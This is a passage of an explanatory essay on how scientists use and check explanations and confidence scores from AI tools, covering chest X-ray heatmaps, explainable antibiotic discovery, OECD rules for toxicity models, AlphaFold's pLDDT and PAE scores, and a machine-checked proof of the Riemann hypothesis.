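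Clinicians could perhaps learn to use heatmaps better, but that would help only if the heatmaps contained information about which predictions were wrong. Chapagai and colleagues checked this without human readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, another in California and two in Hanoi. On a set of findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point of the better network's heatmap fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

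The researchers then calculated how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

*E* = share of the heat inside the chest area / share of the image that this area covers

If the chest area covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, *E* is 1.6. A value of 1 means the heat is no more concentrated there than elsewhere. If sensible-looking heatmaps tended to accompany correct predictions, *E* should be higher for real findings than for false alarms. In most of the tests, *E* barely distinguished the two. For one network, a higher *E* was associated with slightly more mistakes at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the first hospital would have been misleading at the other two.

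The network's own confidence was more useful. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest *E* reduced it only to 50.3%. Adding *E* to the confidence measures barely helped anywhere. This is strong evidence against using the location of the heat as an automatic warning, but weaker evidence about radiologists, who can see more in a heatmap than *E* measures.

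Hatherley and colleagues still defend after-the-fact explanations. They point out that doctors rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. They also recommend combining explanations with other information, such as a model's test results and known weaknesses. The trials support a limited version of this defence. Heatmaps can help radiologists find small lesions, but doctors should not count on them to reveal that a model is biased.

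### From the model to the disease

Researchers also use explanations to learn about the disease itself. Suppose a network reliably predicts which patients with a lung infection will get worse, and a faithful heatmap highlights the lower part of the lungs. The heatmap shows that the network relies on that region. Whether it is also evidence that something there makes the disease dangerous depends on how the network is connected to the disease.

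In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls a lack of evidence for this connection *link uncertainty*. Her first example is a model whose every step is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board still ended up segregated. At first, the model showed only how segregation *could* arise from people's mild preferences for neighbours like themselves. Later research on real cities provided some evidence that such preferences actually contribute to it.

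Sullivan calls the first kind of result a *how-possibly* explanation and the second a *how-actually* explanation. What turns one into the other is evidence about the world, and more detail about the model does not help. She argues that the same is true of neural networks, and compares three that are about equally opaque:

- A network that identifies melanoma from photographs of skin has a strong link, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer.
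- Deep Patient, which predicts many diseases from medical records, has a weaker one. It was surprisingly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that having had the test says little about who is ill. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions.
- A network that guessed sexual orientation from dating photographs has almost none. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it could have relied on grooming and on how people pose.

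Sullivan concludes that the main limit on understanding is a weak link between a model and the phenomenon, and that opacity matters less. The COVID-19 detectors complicate this conclusion because they relied on side markers, even though radiologists know a good deal about how the disease looks on an X-ray, just as dermatologists do about melanoma. Knowledge of the disease supports the link only if the network uses the features that the knowledge is about. Someone has to check whether it does, and heatmaps are one way to do so. Sullivan partly accepts this, since she says that heatmaps can rule out a model that relies on the wrong features, such as one that recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

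In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that checks of reliability and faithfulness can never be enough by themselves. Reliability checks test only a model's predictions, and faithfulness checks test only whether an explanation matches the model, so neither shows whether the model reflects how the disease works. They develop the argument through three cases.

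In the first case, a model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the side markers, that does not predict the diagnosis at other hospitals. Testing the model at another hospital exposes the problem.

In the second, the irrelevant feature accompanies the disease everywhere that anyone can test. Suppose sick patients always lie in one position for their X-rays and healthy patients in another. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease will make identical predictions, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them. An X-ray of a sick patient in the healthy patients' position could, but the ordinary test data contain none. Researchers have to create or find such a case, for example by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do that, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

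The third case is a model that uses no irrelevant features and is right about every possible patient. It may still not work the way the disease does. In chess, Thompson's table and a full search play the same ending equally well, but a faithful description of how one works would be false of the other. Similarly, two models could match a disease perfectly while working differently inside. Each would have a faithful explanation, but at most one explanation would also be true of the disease. A scientist who had only one of the models could not tell whether its explanation was true of the disease just from knowing that the model was reliable and the explanation faithful.

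One possible solution is to build known causes into the model, so that it has to work the way the disease does. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from the model's designer, and that the model can still differ from the disease in whatever the designer left for it to learn.

The argument convincingly rules out inferring how a disease works directly from what a model relies on. It does not show that doctors should distrust a reliable model's predictions, and Oh and Jin agree that reliability can justify believing them. Readable models have the same problem, as the asthma term in the pneumonia model showed.

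Explanations can still suggest hypotheses. Sullivan notes that researchers can use clinical trials or long-term studies to test the patterns that Deep Patient finds. Oh and Jin accept this use, but add that even a good hypothesis needs outside support, because researchers otherwise can't tell a real clue from an accident of the training data. The hypothesis should fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems, or at least be testable.

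For this purpose, an explanation is most useful if it identifies something a scientist can change, such as a fragment of a molecule. If the program for the wheat fungus highlighted a short stretch of the gene it had chosen, the biologist could alter only that stretch and see whether the fungus still infected the plants. She would learn something about the fungus even if the explanation was wrong about how the program worked.

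## Searching for antibiotics: explanations in the form chemists use

Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for new antibiotics using explanations that pick out a fragment of a molecule. *Nature* published their study, *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, online in December 2023. Wong and Collins summarise it in *Nature*'s *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023).

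The target was *Staphylococcus aureus*, including MRSA, a drug-resistant form that causes abscesses and sepsis. The team measured in the laboratory whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium from growing and whether it killed three types of human cell. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to predict both properties for about 12 million other compounds. They kept about three in every 10,000 of these, choosing compounds with high predicted activity against the bacterium, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and chemistry suitable for a drug.

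| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested in the laboratory to train the networks | 39,312 |
| Screened by computer | 12,076,365 |
| Left after filtering | 3,646 |
| Examined for the fragment behind the prediction | 380 |
| Bought and tested to check the predictions | 283 |
| Studied in detail because they shared one promising fragment | 2 |
| Found effective in mice | 1 |

The search ended with two compounds from a new structural class, a family of antibiotics built around the same core. Both worked against MRSA in the laboratory. One also reduced MRSA in mice with two kinds of infection, including a thigh infection that is difficult to treat.

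### How the network reads a molecule

The team used graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of points (atoms) joined by lines (bonds). Each atom starts with a list of numbers describing, for example, its element and electric charge. The network then updates every atom's list using the lists of the atoms bonded to it, and repeats this several times.

A simplified example shows what the repetition achieves. Without its hydrogen atoms, ethanol is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. Suppose each atom starts with just one number, 1 for oxygen and 0 for carbon, and in each round adds its neighbours' numbers to its own.

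| | First carbon | Second carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one round | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After two rounds, an oxygen two bonds away has changed the first carbon's number. A real network uses long lists of numbers and learned weights, so each atom ends up with a detailed description of its surroundings. The network combines these descriptions into one list for the whole molecule and turns that list into a score for predicted activity.

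### Finding the fragment that matters

To explain a high score, the team looked for the smallest connected fragment of the molecule that still scores highly by itself. If *f* is the network's score and *t* a minimum that the researchers choose, the task is to find

the smallest fragment *S* of the molecule for which *f*(*S*) ≥ *t*

In an invented example, a molecule has a central ring with three side groups, A, B and C, and the network gives it a score of 0.60. Removing A lowers the score to 0.58, and removing both A and C lowers it to 0.52. Removing only B lowers it to 0.10. If the minimum score is 0.5, the explanation is the ring with group B attached.

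Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 removable pieces can be combined in more than a million ways. The program instead searches a tree, with the whole molecule at the root and each branch removing another piece. It scores the fragments it reaches and explores mainly the branches that look best. Wong and Collins note that the Go-playing program AlphaGo used a similar search.

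The fragment is arguably a more faithful explanation than LIME's weighted sum, because the original network scores it rather than a substitute model. But this shows only that the fragment is enough for a high score, and other parts of the molecule might be enough too. The network was also trained on whole compounds, so a fragment alone may be unlike anything in its training data, and its score may then mean little.

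Chemists can use this kind of explanation because they already think in fragments. Shapley values would give every atom a share of the score, and the chemist would have to work out which atoms belonged together. Chemists can recognise a fragment, look it up and search for it in other compounds. The team can also sort thousands of candidates into families by fragment and test a few members of each. Fragments suggest further experiments too. If the ring with group B is responsible for the activity, compounds should usually still work when other parts change, but fail when they lose that ring.

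The tests provide some evidence that the fragments were useful. Compounds with a fragment the search had identified were more often active than those without one, and Wong and Collins say the approach substantially increased the rate of true discoveries. Lynn Silver, a consultant who commented on the study for *Nature*, thought the approach "may well improve the odds" of finding new classes of antibiotics compared with random screening. The study did not compare chemists who had the fragments with chemists who had only the scores, so it did not measure an effect of explanations like the one in the game experiments.

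Other groups have built similar tools. The review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes a later network, MFAGCN, that combines the molecular graph with checklists of chemical features. The network also identifies which functional groups, small clusters of atoms with characteristic chemistry, influence a compound's predicted effect.

### How the drug kills bacteria

The fragment did not show how the compounds kill bacteria. Wong and Collins call their models "mechanism agnostic" because the training data recorded only whether bacteria grew, not which part of the cell a compound attacked. Laboratory experiments indicated that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which is part of the proton motive force that cells need to store energy. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*,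 Wong calls this evidence "pretty strong" and says the compounds do not substantially damage human cell membranes.

Drug developers need to know how a compound works to judge whether it is likely to be safe and how to improve it. Jonathan Stokes, a microbiologist at McMaster University in Canada, considers working out the mechanism a bigger obstacle than finding molecules that kill bacteria in a dish. *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, a 2025 account from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes how Stokes's team worked with the lab and used AI to help identify a mechanism.

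The team had found the compound enterololin by ordinary laboratory screening of about 10,000 molecules. It acts against strains of *E. coli* linked to Crohn's disease and spares most other gut bacteria. To find out how it works, the researchers used DiffDock, a program that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. DiffDock starts with a rough guess at the molecule's position and refines it repeatedly until it reaches a likely fit. Within minutes it predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that the bacterium needs to transport lipoproteins (proteins with fats attached).

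The team tested this in three ways. They grew *E. coli* until some became resistant to enterololin, and found that the resistant bacteria had mutations in the genes for LolCDE. They measured which genes the bacteria switched on or off when exposed to the drug. They also used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce production of the suspected target. All three experiments suggested that the drug acts on lipoprotein transport. The work took about six months, compared with 18 months to two years or more for traditional methods.

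DiffDock is also an opaque tool, but, as with the asteroid classifier, that mattered little because people could check its output directly. The resistant mutants would probably have led the team to the same genes without DiffDock, though perhaps more slowly. The team also knew the pathway already. According to *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, Stokes's group had discovered one compound that acts on it, abaucin, and was looking for more. The case is good evidence that such a program can speed up the search for a mechanism, but one correct prediction does not show how often the program is right.

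### Molecules that nobody has made before

AI programs can also design new molecules instead of choosing from a catalogue. These are harder to test, because chemists must first find a way to make them. Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance*, a feature from June 2026, describes how Collins's team designed compounds against *S. aureus* and the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea. Their programs generated several million designs from promising fragments, either by modifying the fragments repeatedly or by adding atoms one at a time. Filters cut these to fewer than 5,000, of which only 90 seemed feasible to make. The team eventually found a company that could make 22, and six of those were active against bacteria.

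Stokes and colleagues tackled the problem with SyntheMol-RL, which assembles molecules from known building blocks using known chemical reactions, so each design comes with a proposed way to make it. A second program predicts each molecule's properties, and SyntheMol-RL learns from those predictions. The proposed reactions don't explain why a molecule should kill bacteria, but a chemist can check them before spending money on making it.

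César de la Fuente's team at the University of Pennsylvania designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Their program, ApexGO, modifies a starting peptide within limits that the researchers set, and people then reject designs likely to cause trouble, such as clumping in solution. The team has made and tested about 100 of these peptides, and about 86% were active against at least one harmful bacterium. Modifying a peptide is a different task from designing a new small molecule, so this rate is not comparable with six out of 22. Other researchers combine generative AI with physics-based simulations to design peptides, as Gavi's *How generative AI and physics can help design new antibiotics* reports.

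All of these compounds were still in preclinical development at the time of the Nature feature, so the evidence for them comes from laboratory cultures and animals.

### What regulators ask of a toxicity prediction

Wong's team could test its candidates, so a wrong prediction cost it a little time and money. Regulators sometimes use a prediction where they have no test result for a chemical. Models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure are called (Q)SARs, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are 38 industrialised countries, set out what should accompany such a model in OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004):

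- a defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect it predicts, since different experiments can measure "toxicity" differently
- an unambiguous algorithm
- a defined domain of applicability, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable
- suitable measures of how well it fits its training data and how well it predicts new cases
- a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

Developers now document their tools under these headings. The software company Lhasa Limited does so for Derek Nexus, which applies rules written by experts, and for Sarah Nexus, a statistical model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations. ACD/Labs' *QMRF Ames Test*, a completed form for another mutation predictor, describes an algorithm that makes a general prediction with a linear model and then corrects it using similar compounds. Its entry on the quality of the experimental data is "No information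 available", so a completed form can still lack important information.

An algorithm can be *unambiguous* without being readable. This principle is meant to let other people reproduce the predictions, and the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), which gives regulators checklists for applying the principles, covers models of any type. A neural network could therefore satisfy the principle if its developers described it fully. Companies often keep parts of their algorithms secret, and under the framework, regulators can decide whether being able to run the software is enough for their purpose.

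The stated range of applicability also protects users from relying on predictions for compounds too different from the training data. A model trained on organic compounds with molecular weights between 100 and 500 may give a compound with a weight of 700 a confident but worthless score. A compound within the weight range may still have structural features that were missing from the training data, so the OECD framework has regulators check for these too. This check is especially important when a fragment-based model predicts that a chemical is harmless, because the training data may not have included the dangerous fragment. If a compound is clearly outside the range, regulators should normally disregard the prediction.

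The principle on mechanism is the only one that includes the words "if possible". The OECD explains in its notes that scientists cannot always identify a mechanism, that a model may have several plausible mechanistic interpretations, and that a model with none can still be useful. Developers must consider whether the model's features could plausibly cause the effect, and record what they find. A stricter rule would exclude accurate models of effects that toxicologists do not yet understand, much as a ban on unexplained drugs would once have excluded aspirin.

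For a fragment-based model, the interpretation might be that a fragment reacts with DNA. Under the OECD framework, developers should also state whether they chose the features to fit a known mechanism or interpreted them after building the model. This matters because people can usually think of a mechanism for a pattern they have already seen.

### Turning scores into sentences

Language models are very good at generating such mechanisms. In the system XpertAI, the chemists Geemi Wellawatte and Philippe Schwaller use methods such as SHAP and LIME to score the features that matter to a prediction. A language model then writes an explanation from the scores and published research. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) includes turning data into explanations among the uses of language models in chemistry, and describes many of the applications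 it reviews as prototypes.

A sentence is easier to read than a column of scores, but it can easily go beyond what the scores support. Suppose the scores show that a chlorine-containing ring and high solubility in fat both raised a compound's predicted activity. A language model might write that the ring helps the compound dissolve into the bacterial membrane and break it open. This could be true, and the language model may have found papers about similar compounds. But the scores show only which features affected the prediction. They contain nothing about membranes, and the two features might just be common among the active compounds in the training data.

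A chemist who believed the sentence could spend months on membrane experiments, or skip the tests that would reveal another target. Developers can reduce the risk by showing the scores beside the text and marking whether each statement comes from the model, comes from a published paper or is a guess. For a toxicity model, they can also leave the mechanism blank, because the OECD asks for one only "if possible".

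## AlphaFold: a confidence score in place of an explanation

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends largely on the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021, biologists had catalogued almost 220 million protein sequences but had experimental structures for only about 55,000 different proteins (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, 2021).

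AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens. It also gives users two estimates of how accurate each part of the structure is likely to be, but unlike the antibiotic networks, it gives no fragment or other reason for the prediction.

### How AlphaFold arrives at a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version, AlphaFold 2, which first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. The aligned sequences contain clues to the protein's shape. If one of two amino acids that touch in the folded protein changes during evolution, a matching change in the other can preserve the fit, so positions that often change together are probably close in space.

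The network stores this information in two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one covering every pair of amino acids in the protein. It passes them through 48 blocks of calculations, which use each table to update the other. Some updates involve three amino acids at a time, because the three distances between them have to be geometrically possible. A final stage turns the tables into atomic positions. The network then feeds its results back in and repeats the process.

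Anyone can read the code, but each entry in the tables is a list of numbers whose meaning nobody chose. Jumper and colleagues looked inside the network by training a separate final stage for every block, which gave them 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For one protein, the network found the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the structure almost to the end. A biologist can watch the shape change without learning why it changes. Gambhir and colleagues call AlphaFold "extremely difficult to interpret", but add that its use of evolutionary history connects its predictions to known biology.

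### Two estimates of error

The first estimate is the *pLDDT*, a score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, or *residue*, in the chain. It predicts the result of an existing test, the lDDT, which compares a predicted structure with a real one. For a given residue, the test finds all the others within 15 ångströms (Å) of it in the real structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The test then checks how well the prediction reproduces the distances to these neighbours:

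lDDT = 100 × (*F*<sub>0.5</sub> + *F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>4</sub>) / 4

where *F*<sub>0.5</sub> is the fraction of the distances that are correct to within 0.5 Å, *F*<sub>1</sub> the fraction correct to within 1 Å, and so on. AlphaFold uses only one atom per residue for this, the central carbon of its backbone. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 10 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. Its lDDT is 100 × (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1) / 4, or 77.5.

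A user has no real structure to compare with, so AlphaFold has to estimate the lDDT. During training, it predicted protein structures that were already known and calculated the true lDDT of each residue in its predictions. A small second network learned to use the main network's final activity for each residue to assign a probability to each range of possible scores. The pLDDT is the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by these probabilities.

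The second estimate is the *predicted aligned error*, or PAE, which has a value for every pair of residues. The PAE for (*x*, *y*) is AlphaFold's estimate of how far, in ångströms, residue *x* would be from its true position if the predicted and real structures were laid over each other to match exactly at residue *y*. The maximum value is 31.75 Å. The value for (*x*, *y*) can differ from the value for (*y*, *x*), because matching the structures at a residue whose orientation is uncertain can swing the rest of the protein far out of position.

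DeepMind added this estimate by training the models further to predict the error for each pair of residues from the table of pairs. It measured the actual errors by comparing the models' predictions with known structures. A protein with 300 residues has 90,000 PAE values, so users usually view them as a coloured square.

### Two well-predicted parts in an unknown arrangement

Many proteins have several *domains*, which are parts that fold independently and are joined by flexible linkers. Suppose a protein has two domains, A and B, and AlphaFold predicts that they are pressed together with a deep groove between them. Nearly every residue in both domains has a pLDDT above 90. A chemist who reads only this score might conclude that the groove is real and start designing a drug to fit it.

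The PAE values, invented here for illustration, would stop her:

| | Structures matched at a residue in A | Structures matched at a residue in B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error in A | 2 Å | 24 Å |
| Expected error in B | 26 Å | 2 Å |

Each domain is accurate on its own, but if the chemist fixed A in its true position, B could be 26 Å from its position in the picture, so the groove may not exist in the real protein.

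The high pLDDT scores are not a mistake, because the lDDT test counts only pairs of residues that are close together in the *real* structure. If the domains are far apart in that structure, no pair with one residue in each domain counts, so a false contact between them does not lower the score.

*PAE*, part of an online course from EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, discusses AlphaFold's structure for a human protein, mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1. Two domains appear close together in the structure, but the PAE shows that their relative position is essentially random. The course warns that people who ignore the PAE can misinterpret how domains are arranged.

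### Scores for people who don't build models

DeepMind and the institute, known as EMBL-EBI, run a free public database of AlphaFold's predictions. It opened in 2021 with about 360,000 structures and had more than 260 million by September 2026, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. Each protein's page shows a rotating three-dimensional picture, coloured by pLDDT in four bands. *Fold or flop*, an assessment of predictions for whole organisms, lists the colours.

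| pLDDT | Label | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | Very high | Dark blue |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | Cyan |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Yellow |
| Below 50 | Very low | Orange |

A square plot of the PAE appears next to the picture, with the residues along both sides and dark green for small errors. The two domains in the example would appear as two dark squares on the diagonal, with pale areas between them. When a user selects part of the plot, the page highlights the same residues in the picture. A biologist can therefore question whether two domains are in the right place without using mathematics.

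The pLDDT is much harder to overlook than the PAE because it colours the structure itself. In *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) describe a redesigned site that shows the PAE plot in a tab about domains, beside a list of the protein's domains. They say the new pages make the data easier for both experts and non-experts to use, and that about 4.5 million people have visited the site. The visitor count is evidence of demand, but only an experiment could show whether visitors interpret the scores correctly. In *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology*, Goulet and Cambillau (2022) considered a solid background in structural biology essential for interpreting the predictions.

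Even experts can misread AlphaFold's files. The database stores each pLDDT score in a column that crystallographers normally use to record how much an atom's position varies. A high number there usually means less certainty, but in AlphaFold's files it means more. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy et al., 2024) reports that the main crystallography software packages now convert the scores when they import a prediction.

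### Tests against experiments

The first strong evidence for AlphaFold 2 came from CASP, a competition held every two years. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently worked out but not yet released, so nobody can fit a program to the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. This record is one reason philosophers cite AlphaFold in debates about trusting opaque tools.

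CASP showed that the structures were usually accurate. Users also need to know whether the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that predictions with a given score turn out, on average, to be as accurate as the score implies. Jumper and colleagues checked this on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. The line that best fitted the results was

true lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 therefore had a true score of about 89 on average, which is excellent calibration. But individual chains varied around the line (the correlation was 0.76), so a particular prediction can still be wrong.

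Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions directly with experimental data. Researchers usually pass X-rays through a protein crystal, use the resulting pattern to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms to that map. Because published models can contain errors, Terwilliger's team made 102 new maps without using those models. They did use AlphaFold's predictions, which should have favoured AlphaFold if anything. The published models still matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

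The team also measured how far each residue was from its position in the published model.

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Same protein in two different crystals* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

Predictions with higher scores were more accurate, but one in ten of the residues with the highest scores was more than 2 Å out of place. The last row shows that the natural flexibility of proteins can explain only part of this. This error rate does not mean that the pLDDT is badly calibrated, because the team laid each whole prediction over the published model. A residue could therefore be far from its proper place because an entire domain had shifted, even if its immediate surroundings were correct. The PAE is the score meant to indicate such shifts.

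A second test removed the effect of shifts. Each residue has a side chain that sticks out from the backbone and often carries out the protein's chemistry. The team attached AlphaFold's side chains to the published backbones. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, about 20% of the side chains pointed in a substantially different direction from the published ones, and 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For the same protein in two crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold was wrong just as often on residues that the original researchers had singled out as important as on the rest.

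How much these errors matter depends on the task. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of about 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, whose structures often differ by 2 or 3 Å. The same error could ruin an attempt to work out how a drug fits into a protein. They recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming important details by experiment. Crystallographers already use the predictions this way. A predicted structure can serve as the starting model needed to interpret X-ray data, and has worked for some proteins where every earlier starting model had failed.

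The proteins in the sample were easier to predict than many that biologists study. In the sample, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% of all residues in human proteins. The error rates for the lower bands are less certain because they are based on few residues.

### Where the scores need care

According to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a region can have a low pLDDT because it has no fixed shape or because AlphaFold lacks the information to predict its shape. The first cause is common. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that 37% to 50% of residues in human proteins are disordered, meaning that they have no stable structure. Using low pLDDT alone, they identified disordered residues with an AUC of 0.897. AlphaFold 2 usually draws long disordered regions as loose ribbons. They say people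 should read these ribbons as a prediction of disorder, not as a structure.

A user cannot tell from a low score alone whether a region is disordered or AlphaFold lacked the information to predict it. One clue is the number of related sequences, because Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30. The database now includes the aligned sequences, so a biologist can check how many there are. If a region has hundreds of related sequences and still scores poorly, disorder is a more likely reason than lack of information.

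A high confidence score can also mislead. The human protein 4E-BP2 is disordered on its own and folds when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold confidently predicts the folded shape, which was in its training data. That prediction is correct for the bound protein but wrong for the unbound one.

AlphaFold also handles some mutations poorly. A mutation can make a protein too unstable to fold, and FEBS Network's *AlphaFold protein structure predictions* points out that AlphaFold is not trained to recognise this. Suppose the biologist with the wheat fungus alters a short stretch of her gene and the fungus stops infecting plants. That stretch may have a special role in infection, or the change may have stopped the whole protein from folding. A confident AlphaFold structure for the altered protein would not show which.

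AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It generates a structure by starting from randomly placed atoms and gradually removing the randomness. Its developers reported that this method can produce plausible-looking structure in regions that are actually disordered. They reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions, which show disordered regions as loose ribbons, to the training data. The false structures usually still get low confidence scores, but a user who ignores the scores can no longer rely on disordered regions looking strange.

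### Calibration for new kinds of cases

Users can use a confidence score to decide when to rely on a result, but the score doesn't explain why the result holds. If they had an explanation, they could sometimes judge whether it applied to an unusual protein. With only a score, they depend on someone having checked its calibration on similar proteins.

The score also doesn't measure whether the input sequence is correct. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human structures no longer matched the sequences in the standard catalogue of proteins, which had changed since DeepMind made the predictions. A structure could have a high pLDDT even if its sequence was outdated. The 2025 update of the database made it consistent with the catalogue again.

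Newer programs predict structures for less familiar proteins. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub released 1.1 billion structures predicted by its program ESMFold2, many of them for proteins known only from DNA in soil, seawater and other environments. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) quotes scientists who expect the collection to be very useful. But the computational biologist Martin Steinegger wanted to know how well the program works on proteins very unlike those already known, where his team had found the first ESMFold weak. Those proteins also have the fewest experimental structures against which to calibrate a confidence score.

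AlphaFold 2 was also much less accurate for protein chains whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins, and later versions added scores for the *interface* where two proteins meet. These scores rank predictions, but a raw score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert the scores into probabilities that an interface meets a set standard of accuracy. Their method, isotonic calibration, uses protein complexes whose structures are known. For example, if 60% of the interfaces with raw scores near 0.8 met the standard, a new interface with that score would get a probability of about 60%. The only constraint is that a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. A biologist can act on these probabilities more easily than on raw scores, provided her proteins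 resemble the ones used for calibration.

Google DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team but kept the database and prediction server online, according to *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026). John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, told Randolph that problems such as predicting how proteins change shape and how molecules bind to them "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

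Research teams now compete to estimate how accurate predicted protein structures are. Mao and Yang (2026) report in Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories at the 2026 CASP in Rome, and also in tasks that involved estimating accuracy. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side, assesses the resulting structures and chooses the best.

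General-purpose AI agents are still poor at judging their own protein predictions. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) tested agents that write and run their own code. With access to databases of sequences and structures, the agents predicted protein structures reasonably well, but they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. AlphaFold 2 makes the same kind of choice by running five versions of its network and keeping the structure with the highest confidence score.

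## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machine and read by nobody

AlphaFold's confidence scores are only estimates, so biologists still confirm important details by experiment. Mathematicians can get more than an estimate from a computer, because a program can check every step of a formal proof. In November 2026 they relied on such a check to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them had read.

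The Riemann zeta function encodes the prime numbers. For complex numbers *s* with a real part above 1, it equals 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …, and there is one natural way to extend it to all other values except *s* = 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the function is zero only at the "trivial" points −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026) explains why the hypothesis matters in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. It puts the tightest possible limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and thousands of earlier results assumed that it was true. Alpöge also proved the matching statement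 for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which govern the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

Alpöge released a four-page note and code in Lean, the language in which most recent formal proofs are written, but no paper. The code had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Maier observed that nobody could explain it from beginning to end. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number-theory blogger Persiflage (2026) welcomed the proof while repeating that "understanding is the goal".

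Alpöge joked in his note that an unpublished written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and early accounts, including Maier's, reported that as its length. He admitted the joke on 23 November and apologised for the confusion, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑* (2026), adds that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour. Nobody has given a serious page count.

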